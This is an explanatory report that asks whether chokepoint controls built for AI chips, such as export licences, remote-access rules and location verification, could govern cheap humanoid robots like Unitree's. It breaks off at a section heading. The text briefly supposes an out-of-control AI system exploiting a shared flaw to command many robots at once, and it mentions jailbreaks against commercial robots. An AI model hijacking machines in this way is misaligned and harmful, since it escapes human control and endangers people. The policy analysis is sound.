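# Can governance chokepoints work once capable robots are cheap and widely sold?

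## What a chokepoint is, and why cheap robots put it in question

Many plans for governing artificial intelligence depend on the fact that very few companies can make the specialised chips that train the largest AI models, and not many more own data centres big enough to use them. A government that wants to know who is training such models, or wants to stop someone, can start with those companies. Overseeing AI by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres that train and run it is usually called compute governance. The companies sit at a chokepoint, a stage in a technology's production, sale or operation that few actors control and most users must pass through.

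Robots may have no such stage. Walking robots with arms also need chips and an AI model, but dozens of firms are developing these robots, and they hope to sell them to households and small businesses as well as large factories. A regulator can watch a few chip makers, but it is harder to say what it should watch when shops sell robots the way they sell laptops. The answer depends on what made chips easy to watch.

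### Few suppliers and no substitutes

The word "chokepoint" used to mean a place, such as the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil passes. Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official interviewed in *How are the US and China weaponising the global economy?* (Diggle and Bartholomew, 2025), defines an economic chokepoint as a part of the world economy that one country dominates and that has few or no substitutes. Market share alone is not enough. A country could make 90 per cent of the world's clothing and still have little power over its customers, because they could start a T-shirt industry within months. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals, and other countries would need many years to replace that capacity.

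In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) studied the internet and SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. They found that a state with authority over such a hub can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, and observe what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Compute governance relies on both. They also found that this power fails when the state lacks the right institutions or the market has no hub. The European Union, for example, had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could act through SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously. Oil has so many suppliers that the trade has "no single point of control".

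Lawyers have a version of the same idea. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud, liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. A chip maker under compute governance is a gatekeeper in this sense, because it has done nothing wrong itself but others would need its chips to commit the misconduct.

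Why chips in particular? Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties.

- **Detectability.** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one large building. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling, which is hard to hide.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, since each reader can copy it for almost nothing.
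- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second, so a law can set a threshold in numbers.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** In 2024 one company, TSMC of Taiwan, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced.

Concentration supports the other three, since something made in only one factory is easier to count and withhold. Chips rate high on all four. Finished AI models come from a similarly small group of developers, but Sastry and colleagues rate them low on detectability and quantifiability. That difference matters a good deal for robots, because they carry a model on board.

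### The tools a government has

Five kinds of measure come up often. An export control bans the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or requires a permit for it. A know-your-customer rule requires the seller to check who a buyer is and what the purchase is for. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in 2025, directed officials to write such a rule for foreign customers renting enough computing power to train a very large model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that this much computing costs at least $100 million, so the check would not have applied to ordinary customers. Licensing goes further by requiring official permission to make, sell, own or use something.

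Product authorisation applies to the design rather than the buyer, and requires officials or accredited testers to approve a model before anyone may sell it. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, recommend mandatory testing and certification of this sort for AI-driven robots, arguing that existing robot rules suit machines with little autonomy and no continuous learning. Built-in limits are restrictions that the maker places in the device itself. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, list caps on speed and grip strength, receivers that keep a robot away from marked sites, and software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. Most of the other tools apply before or during the sale, but a built-in limit keeps working afterwards for as long as the owner leaves it alone.

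### Five layers of a robot

A chokepoint may exist in any of the products that make up a robot: the parts, the finished body, the low-level control software, the AI model and the online services.

Robot parts include motors, gears, batteries, sensors and processors. According to *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a survey of the robot supply chain for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Japanese firm Harmonic Drive Systems holds 80 per cent of the market for the precision gears it makes. Batteries, cameras and microcontrollers, by contrast, come off the shelf, and their makers sell mostly to other industries. A control on the gears would affect a small market, while a control on cameras would affect many buyers who have nothing to do with robots.

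Competition is visible among the makers of finished robots. VerWey cites a count of at least 38 companies developing 47 humanoid robots. But four long-established firms hold an estimated 75 per cent of the market for industrial robots, such as the arms that weld cars, so a robot market may consolidate rather than fragment as it matures. A regulator would then have only a few firms to deal with.

Low-level control software turns a command such as "step forward" into currents in the motors and keeps the machine upright. The maker normally writes this software, which usually includes any caps on speed or force. The AI model runs above it. In many new robots this is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Training such a model can take a data centre, so compute governance may cover training, but running the model is harder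 to control this way. VerWey judges that ordinary commercial processors already provide more than enough computing for most current robots. Some developers, including Nvidia, also publish their robot models for anyone to download. The last layer is online services, which include user accounts, software updates, remote operation and any AI that runs on the company's servers instead of in the robot.

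Suppliers at different layers keep control for different lengths of time, which a list of market shares does not show. A gear maker can refuse to supply a robot factory, but has no control over a robot once the gear is inside it. A company that publishes a model has no control over a copy once someone downloads it. A service provider can close an account years after the robot is sold, which matters if the robot still needs the account. A modest share of the market for a service that owners cannot do without may therefore give more control over robots already in use than a near monopoly in gears.

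### What changes when robots become a commodity

A commodity robot is a capable robot that several makers sell at a price many people or small firms can pay, with interchangeable parts and software. Today's robots only partly meet this definition. Some already sell at low prices, with those from the Chinese maker Unitree the best known, but VerWey notes that each manufacturer still uses its own set of parts. Capability is also limited. In February 2026, VerWey described humanoids that could finish a half marathon but struggled to find their way down a street unaided.

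Commodity robots lack most of the advantages that the four properties of AI chips give regulators. A household supply can recharge a typical humanoid's battery, which stores two to four kilowatt-hours, overnight, so officials can't find the owner by looking for power lines or cooling towers. A seller can refuse a customer, but the customer can try another seller or buy second-hand, and a know-your-customer rule at the shop records only the first buyer. Officials could easily count robots, but they would learn little from the total. The same robot can be harmless in one room and dangerous in another, so no single figure is as informative about a robot as operations per second is about a chip.

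Compute governance was never meant to cover mass-market goods, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware from it, partly to protect privacy. This exclusion was practical because, by their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so rules could target them without affecting most people. Rules for commodity robots would have to apply to nearly everyone who owns one.

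The problem gets worse as the installed base, meaning the robots already sold and still working, grows. Suppose owners have 500,000 robots of evenly spread ages, and each lasts ten years. If a government bans new sales and every seller obeys, about 250,000 of them will still be running five years later. Only a recall, an update that owners accept, or a rule on use can reach those. This is why Vermeer and colleagues want governments to settle designs and standards early, while changing them is still cheap.

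### Hijackers, hostile owners and leakage

Two kinds of people might misuse a robot: a hijacker, who takes over someone else's machine, and a hostile owner, who means to do harm with a robot they own and can modify. Vermeer and colleagues write mostly about hijackers. Their worst case is a state or an out-of-control AI system that exploits a flaw common to many robots and commands them all at once. Encrypted control links and signed updates, which the robot installs only if they carry the maker's digital signature, are sensible defenses against hijacking, and the owner wants them to work.

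A hostile owner who wants to remove the lock has physical access to the robot and as much time as the job takes. They might replace the control software or the computer that runs it. Vermeer and colleagues concede in a footnote that designing for safety mainly constrains responsible actors, and that malicious ones require further measures. Physical limits are more robust than software ones. Vermeer and colleagues observe that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. The same is true when the attacker is the owner. But making a robot weaker also makes it less useful to everyone else.

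Protecting against one of these people can even help the other. If only the manufacturer can change a robot's software, a hostile owner has a harder time, but anyone who breaks into the manufacturer's update system, or can give the company orders, gains control of every robot at once. Sastry and colleagues raise the same worry about remote off-switches in chips. The two threats also overlap because either an owner or an intruder can try jailbreaking, which means using crafted instructions to get an AI model past its safety training. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which jailbreaking worked on commercial robots.

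No control catches everything. Leakage is the share of devices, buyers or uses that escape it, and how much leakage a society can put up with depends on what one escaped unit can do. A rough sum shows why:

expected harm per year = units in use × share that leaks × chance that a leaked unit is misused × harm per misuse

If there are a million robots, 1 per cent of them escape a control, and one is misused each year for every thousand that escape, there will be ten incidents a year. The police can cope with ten broken doors, but if each incident kills a crowd, the control has failed even though it works on 99 per cent of robots. This estimate is probably too low, because people who mean harm look for gaps in the control and so end up with a disproportionate share of the robots that escape it.

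Chips and robots differ more on this point than on any of the four properties. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, so fifty smuggled chips are little help, and a leaky export control can still slow a rival down. A robot, however, is useful on its own. A control that stops only bulk buyers therefore does nothing to prevent harm that takes a single robot. If the harm requires hundreds acting together, as in the RAND paper's imagined attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, stopping bulk buyers or securing the shared software might be enough.

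### Does control fade, or does it move?

One view is that control weakens as hardware spreads. Farrell and Newman's exception for markets with many suppliers supports this view, as does their warning that each use of a chokepoint gives its targets a reason to build a way around it. They report that Beijing began to rethink its reliance on foreign chip makers when the United States moved to cut off the Chinese firm ZTE. Vermeer and colleagues favour regulation but doubt that audits and inspections could keep up with the number of robots they expect. On this view, governments should spend less effort on who owns a robot and more on guarding likely targets and punishing misuse.

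The other view is that control moves to another layer. Personal computers became a commodity while a few firms kept control of the operating system. If robot bodies also become a commodity, power may end up with the makers of precision gears, the developers of the best AI models or the companies that run the online services. People who hold this view can cite VerWey's finding that little-known firms in Japan and Germany control key components. They can also argue that most owners never modify anything, so most machines run on their default settings most of the time.

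Both could be right about different people. A default that governs 95 per cent of owners gives real protection against carelessness and hijackers, but almost none against the one owner who intends an attack. Resolving the dispute therefore depends on whether a hostile owner still needs something from the concentrated layer after the sale. Owners mostly do not if their robot works offline with software they can replace.

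Evidence on this has to come from controls that governments and companies have already tried or proposed for chips, drones, printers, AI models and robots. Four questions allow us to compare these controls. Does the control bind the maker, the seller, all owners, or only owners who would have complied anyway? What gets past the control, and how much harm can one such unit do? Whom does the control burden, including honest users who lose a feature or wait for a permit? What evidence is there that it changed what people could do?

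## AI chips: the controls that robot policy would copy

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, so compute governance now has a record of about four years. Chips are a favourable test because they rate high on all four properties that make computing power governable. If controls on chips are often evaded, similar controls on robots sold in ordinary shops would probably be evaded more often.

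### A supply chain that widens

The chain is narrowest at its start, where TSMC makes chips with ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. TSMC's nearest rival is Samsung of South Korea. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's in total computing power.

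After that the supply chain widens quickly. Firms such as Dell and Super Micro build the chips into servers, distributors resell the servers, and data-centre operators rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held just over 60 per cent of the cloud market in 2025, but the rest includes many "neoclouds", younger firms that mostly rent out AI chips.

Chipmaking machines are easier to control than AI chips, partly because there are fewer firms to watch. ASML also keeps some power over its advanced lithography machines after the sale, because they need regular attention from its engineers. Each is about the size of a bus, whereas a server fits in a van and runs without any help from Nvidia. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would use the machines' dependence on servicing by making companies such as ASML get US permission before servicing restricted tools in China, according to Faisal (2026),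 in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

### Licences, screening and rented chips

An exporter first calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the score US rules use to measure how powerful it is. TPP is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. If a chip is above the legal threshold, the exporter must then check the destination, the buyer, the intended use and the country where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. If any of these means a licence is required, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export office.

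Sellers therefore do most of the screening, and officials see an application only if the seller thinks the sale needs one. The Singapore firm Megaspeed shows how little this screening can catch. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the controls to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore company, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner, according to press reports cited in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). Megaspeed had no customers and finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. Because it was not Chinese on paper, it then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence.

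Renting chips was even simpler, and generally legal. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could pay to use one in Malaysia over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The rule counts networked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work among them. It also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

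The new rule partly overlaps with the cloud know-your-customer plan that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, but the two differ in purpose. The older plan would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report large training runs. The new rule screens for Chinese ownership, so a dangerous customer from anywhere else could pass.

| Measure | What it does | Position in early December 2026 |
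|---|---|---|
| Licences for China | Covers advanced chips sold to China or to Chinese-owned firms elsewhere | In force; officials have considered sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, case by case |
| Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Covers countries with a high risk of diversion; exempts US-owned buyers that meet reporting rules | In force since 19 November |
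| Remote-access rule | Covers data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese firms | In force; existing services have 90 days to get a licence |
| Cloud know-your-customer rule | Would have US cloud firms identify foreign customers | Proposed in 2024; the president revoked the order behind its AI provisions in 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Would have set up worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights | Dropped; never enforced, formally rescinded in November |
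| Chip Security Act | Would require location or inventory checks on exported chips | Cleared to join the annual defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared to join the same bill |
| MATCH Act | Would tighten controls on chipmaking machines | Cleared to join the same bill |

The controls also hurt honest buyers. Since the November rule, Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order, and banks have frozen loans for related projects, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis.

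### How much gets through

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker, and two other men with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors did not name the server maker, but Reuters identified it as Super Micro (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis). Super Micro faces no charges and says it cooperated.

Reuters reported that at least $2.5 billion worth of goods were smuggled, but the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives $2.5 billion as the value of the servers that the intermediary bought in 2024 and 2025. It gives a figure for diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of the servers allegedly went to China. Prosecutors also allege that the men filled a warehouse with thousands of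 non-working replicas, first for the manufacturer's auditors and later for a Commerce Department inspection.

Power demand provides another check, which is harder to fool. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the servers in this case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand, home of the firm that reportedly received them, has only a few hundred megawatts in total. The same check would not work for a shipment of robots, because they charge from wall sockets.

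Estimates of the total differ because analysts measure different things:

- **One route over two years.** China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a sign of smuggling on roughly that scale.
- **Public trade data for 2026.** Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion worth of suspicious shipments.
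- **Everything so far.** Nanos and colleagues also put the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At the power draw of H100s that would be around 1.2 million chips, or fewer if many are newer models that use more electricity each.
- **Share of China's supply.** Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and rented ones abroad together make up almost half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies.

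The trade figures are weaker evidence than they look. Customs codes group AI servers with ordinary ones, and some mismatch is normal because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it sent them. Nanos and colleagues infer that the goods are AI servers from their average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, a reasonable but indirect method. Grunewald's share also includes rentals that circumvented the purpose of the control but were mostly lawful at the time.

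Individual cases are no clearer. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling on its own and denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. He did not say how many chips were being smuggled, which McGuire, a former US official who favours tighter controls,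 considers the most important thing the hearing failed to establish.

The export controls have probably achieved something, though less than their designers wanted. Somala and Bye argue that they restrict the changes Huawei most needs to increase production, and that Huawei is unlikely to catch Nvidia by 2030. If Grunewald is right, Chinese developers get nearly half their computing power through smuggling or foreign rental, so they have to pay middlemen and risk being cut off. The November rule has increased that risk. The controls on chipmaking machines, which are the reason smuggled chips are worth so much, seem to have held better than the controls on chips.

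Chip controls succeed in this sense if they leave a rival country with less computing power than it would otherwise have, so they may succeed even if a million chips are smuggled. Nobody would judge a control on dangerous robots by that standard.

### Checking where a chip is

Much of the smuggling depends on officials not knowing where a chip goes after its first delivery. Location verification would tell them, and its best-known form uses the speed of light. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, it works in four steps:

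1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip.
2. The chip replies with a message signed by a cryptographic key inside it, which proves that this particular chip is answering.
3. The server measures how long the round trip took.
4. Since no signal can beat light, the time sets an upper limit on the distance.

Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres for the signal to get there and back in time. Mainland China is farther away than that, so the chip can't be there. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer, so a late reply is only a reason to investigate. A missing reply is also a reason to investigate, since a smuggler may keep the chip offline.

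The method reveals less than GPS tracking would, because it gives a maximum distance instead of a position and does not monitor the chip's workload. It is also cheap. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the software update might cost under $1 million and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The landmark servers would then cost at most about $12.5 million a year, far less than the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case.

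Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser than the term "location verification" suggests. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets it choose among several kinds, including periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections at predictable times give smugglers a chance to prepare. The alleged warehouse of replicas suggests that this flaw is serious.

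The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The final text was not yet public when Faisal reported this the next day, so the deadline and the choice of mechanism could still change.

Industry groups have called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a technical review first. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, described them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Supporters reply that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key and that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom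 America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it has since announced that neocloud customers outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. The claim that tracking is infeasible therefore now looks weak.

The commercial objection is more convincing. Foreign buyers may distrust a chip that reports information to the US government, and Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about hidden controls. If enough customers switched to Huawei, the United States would lose the chokepoint it was trying to protect. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to supply them, which supports acting soon, but the objection will get stronger as Chinese production grows.

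Even perfect location data would not prevent all misuse, because the wrong person can use a chip that is where it should be. The remote-access rule is meant to address this for chips. The same kind of misuse would be the main problem with robots, because a hostile owner might never take a robot out of the town where they bought it.

### A threshold that catches less each year

Smuggling gets chips past a control, but progress in AI can also weaken the control legally, because developers find ways to get the same results with less computing. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

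Take a model that costs $100 million to train on 20,000 chips, and suppose a government sets its threshold for oversight exactly there. If the cost and the number of chips both fell at Epoch's rate, the same capability would need:

| Years later | Training cost | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 20,000 |
| 1 | $7.7 million | 1,500 |
| 2 | $590,000 | 120 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 9 |

After three years a small firm could train the model in a back room, and the threshold would not apply to it.

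This is close to a worst case. Epoch measured the cost of getting answers of a certain quality from a model, and the cost of training a model may fall more slowly. Some of the decline also comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't affect a threshold set in operations. If the cost fell threefold each year, the model would still cost $3.7 million and need about 740 chips in the third year. The trend would be the same, but regulators would have several more years.

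Defenders of compute governance accept the erosion but argue that the most capable models are the ones that matter. Frontier developers use efficiency gains to make better models, so they keep building bigger clusters. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a leading cluster equivalent to 20,000 chips would grow to about 720,000 in three years, too large for anyone to overlook. The researcher Lennart Heim made a version of this case when GPT-4 was new, in the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. Heim thought that controlling computing power would keep the best-equipped and hopefully most responsible developers ahead for some years, and that they could use their better models for defence during that time.

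Whether that reply works for robots depends on how much capability the harm requires. Controls that cover the frontier still restrict an attack that only the best model in the world could plan. But a robot needs only a good enough model to carry an object through a door to a particular person, and once such a model is cheap, further progress at the frontier makes little difference. Better models elsewhere might help the police detect the plan, but they would not stop the robot from reaching that person.

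### The computer inside the robot

Governments might instead try to control the robot's onboard computer. Many advanced robots run their AI on a module about the size of a paperback or smaller, often from Nvidia's Jetson series. Nvidia launched the most powerful version, Jetson Thor, in August 2025 at $3,499 for a developer kit, or $2,999 per module for orders of a thousand. A much weaker kit, the Jetson Orin Nano Super, went on sale in December 2024 for $249.

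US export rules have mostly not restricted such modules. The chip rules of October 2023 exempted processors that score below 4,800 TPP and that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. Thor scores roughly 4,100, based on Nvidia's published specifications, so a successor about a sixth faster would exceed the limit. A fixed threshold on these chips therefore covers more products over time, whereas a fixed threshold on training covers fewer. Officials would then have to raise the threshold or start licensing ordinary robot parts. Nvidia could also design a product to stay below the threshold, as it did when it released a slightly slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China after the 2023 rules restricted the original.

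The module does poorly on the four properties. It fails on detectability because Thor draws at most 130 watts, about as much as a large television, and sits inside the robot's body. As with a whole robot, buyers can be excluded only at the point of sale. The module does best on quantifiability, because officials can count modules and measure their speed. But a speed limit low enough to rule out dangerous robots would also rule out useful ones. The remote-access rule applies to a data centre at 12 million TPP, nearly three thousand times what one Thor provides.

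Nvidia has a real lead in robot chips, which depend on the same few advanced factories as its data-centre chips, so a government could use this concentration to slow another country's robot industry for a while. Restrictions would barely affect an individual, because VerWey finds that ordinary commercial processors, which are already in shops, are enough for most current robots. The model can also run on a desktop computer in the same building, which sends instructions to the robot by radio. To keep suitable processors away from one hostile owner, a government would have to restrict a large part of the market for personal computers.

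## Unitree's low-cost robots: what the maker controls and what the owner can change

If nobody can keep processors away from a hostile owner, a regulator might turn to the company that builds the robot's body and writes its control software. Unitree Robotics, based in Hangzhou, China, is a good test case because it sells walking robots for less than almost anyone else. It had built about 18,000 humanoids by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

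### How cheap the robots are

Unitree's first four-legged robot cost $45,000 in 2018. Its current model, the Go2, costs $1,600 to $2,800 depending on the version and region (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, 2026). Humanoid prices are falling too. Unitree's H1 cost roughly $90,000 in 2024. The smaller G1, which is 132 centimetres tall, now starts at about $13,500 (Humanoid.guide, *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*). The still smaller R1 starts at $4,900 (Fankhauser, *Unitree R1 Review*, 2026). In April 2026, Unitree launched a two-armed humanoid starting at $3,930 (CnTechPost, *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930*, 2026).

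Many buyers pay more than the base price. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the G1's price before tax at $27,300, down from over $50,000 within the previous 12 to 18 months. MIT lists a $60,000 quote for the G1 EDU, the version for researchers, which it bought with a dexterous hand in December 2025. But Unitree still has plenty of room to cut prices. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a G1's parts cost $8,976, which leaves Unitree about two-thirds of the $27,300 price before its other expenses.

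Rivals have followed Unitree in selling low-priced humanoids. EngineAI, another Chinese company, was already offering its PM01 for $13,700 in early 2025, according to *Humanoid Robot Price Break*. In *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, the technology writer Koetsier (2026) links to his review of a $3,555 humanoid that he calls slow and basic. Knuhtsen and colleagues count about 200 humanoid companies in China.

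Humanoids are nearly a commodity in price and number of sellers, but they are not interchangeable, since each maker still uses its own parts and software. Someone who has learned to modify a G1 would have to redo much of the work to modify another company's robot.

### How many there are

Estimates of the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 range from about 13,000 to 15,000. The higher figure comes from an Associated Press report, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026), which also puts China's market share at roughly 85 per cent. Unitree and its Shanghai rival AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000, while the US companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most.

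Every count of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 exceeds the total for 2025, but the counts differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three of them, and Koetsier reports a fourth, from the research firm IDC. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) and Counterpoint Research (2026) break down shipments by maker.

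| Who counted, first half of 2026 | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | over 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | not given |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | 95% |
| A Chinese industry alliance | over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone | not given | not given | not given |

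Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as a humanoid. Unitree excludes humanoid-like machines on wheels, which some other makers sell, from its total. Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in the third quarter, for a nine-month total above 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

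Adding the 2025 figure gives an installed base of a little over 50,000 humanoids. By comparison, China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025 alone, according to the Berlin research institute MERICS. IDC expects humanoid shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030. If that forecast is even roughly right, a design rule adopted soon would cover most of the humanoids in use by then, but by waiting until 2030, regulators would miss hundreds of thousands of robots already sold.

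Unitree listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in August 2026. Its prospectus shows that more than 40 per cent of its revenue came from outside China in each of the three reporting periods, but that the US share fell from 19.5 to 13.3 per cent in the latest one, according to Ma (2026), in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) puts Unitree's profit for the first nine months of 2026 at 387 million yuan, on revenue of 1.82 billion yuan (about $270 million).

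Who buys the robots matters more for control. Humanoid.guide cites a report that 74 per cent of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2025 went to universities, research institutions and individual developers. These customers buy a robot to change what it does, so Unitree would lose much of its market if it locked its robots completely.

### What they can do without help

Unitree's humanoids can walk, keep their balance when pushed, and perform dances and martial arts that engineers have trained them to do. One has reached a peak speed of 10 metres per second, slightly below Usain Bolt's average speed in his world-record 100 metres. The robots are much worse at ordinary work with their hands. When Unitree showed a humanoid washing dishes and folding clothes in November 2025, a person was controlling it in real time (zhangxinyue, 2025).

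Strength is another limit. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a G1 with its arms bent can carry five kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes, and then typically needs 5 to 10 minutes to cool down. With its arms stretched out, it can hold the same weight for about a minute. They estimate that up to 250 Unitree humanoids went to productive industrial jobs or trials in 2025, mostly to move light boxes, and that people were still operating most of them remotely in mid-2026.

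The newest evidence shows progress in narrow jobs. Robots from the Chinese firm Galbot have moved from trials to regular operation in pharmacies, according to Infox.ru's account of Counterpoint's December figures. It describes humanoid use in factories, warehouses and logistics as still mostly experimental. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 per cent of shipments went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. A buyer in late 2026 therefore can't expect a cheap humanoid to run an errand across town straight out of the box.

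This limits accidents and large-scale misuse more than it limits a single hostile owner. Someone who wants a robot to enter a room and push something over can steer it remotely, using their own judgement in place of the robot's. Needing an operator does limit how many robots someone can use at once, because one person can't steer fifty robots through fifty buildings. If the models improve, that protection will disappear without any change to the robots already sold.

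### Which layers stay with Unitree

Balance and walking run on the robot's own computer, since a robot that had to wait for a distant server would fall over. A handheld controller also works without the internet. Unitree's servers support other functions, including software updates, operation over the internet, and spoken conversation on robots that use an online language model. The servers also record which user account owns each robot.

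The EDU versions give buyers much more freedom. A G1 EDU has one computer for Unitree's motion software and a second for the buyer's programs. Those programs can send simple instructions, such as "walk forward", and leave the rest to Unitree's software. They can also command the joints directly, which researchers need to do to test their own walking software. Any limits in Unitree's walking software then stop applying, although protections inside the motors may remain. Buyers don't need to hack the robot to do this, because the EDU version includes this access.

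Hobbyists have sometimes gained similar access to Unitree's cheaper consumer robot dogs by unlocking programming functions that the company meant to reserve for more expensive editions. Most of them wanted to run experiments without paying several times the price. Their success still shows that Unitree's division between consumer and developer robots is partly commercial, and that a patient owner can get around it.

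An update can change nearly all of the robot's software. Unitree could use one to repair a flaw, improve the robot's gait, lower its top speed or remove a function. Updates work as a safety control only if the robot accepts them from Unitree and refuses them from anyone else. *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw that lets an unauthorised person alter an update file, which a Go2 or other Unitree model may then accept as genuine. An owner could exploit such a weakness to remove a limit, or an intruder could use it to plant malicious software.

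### Two security studies from 2025

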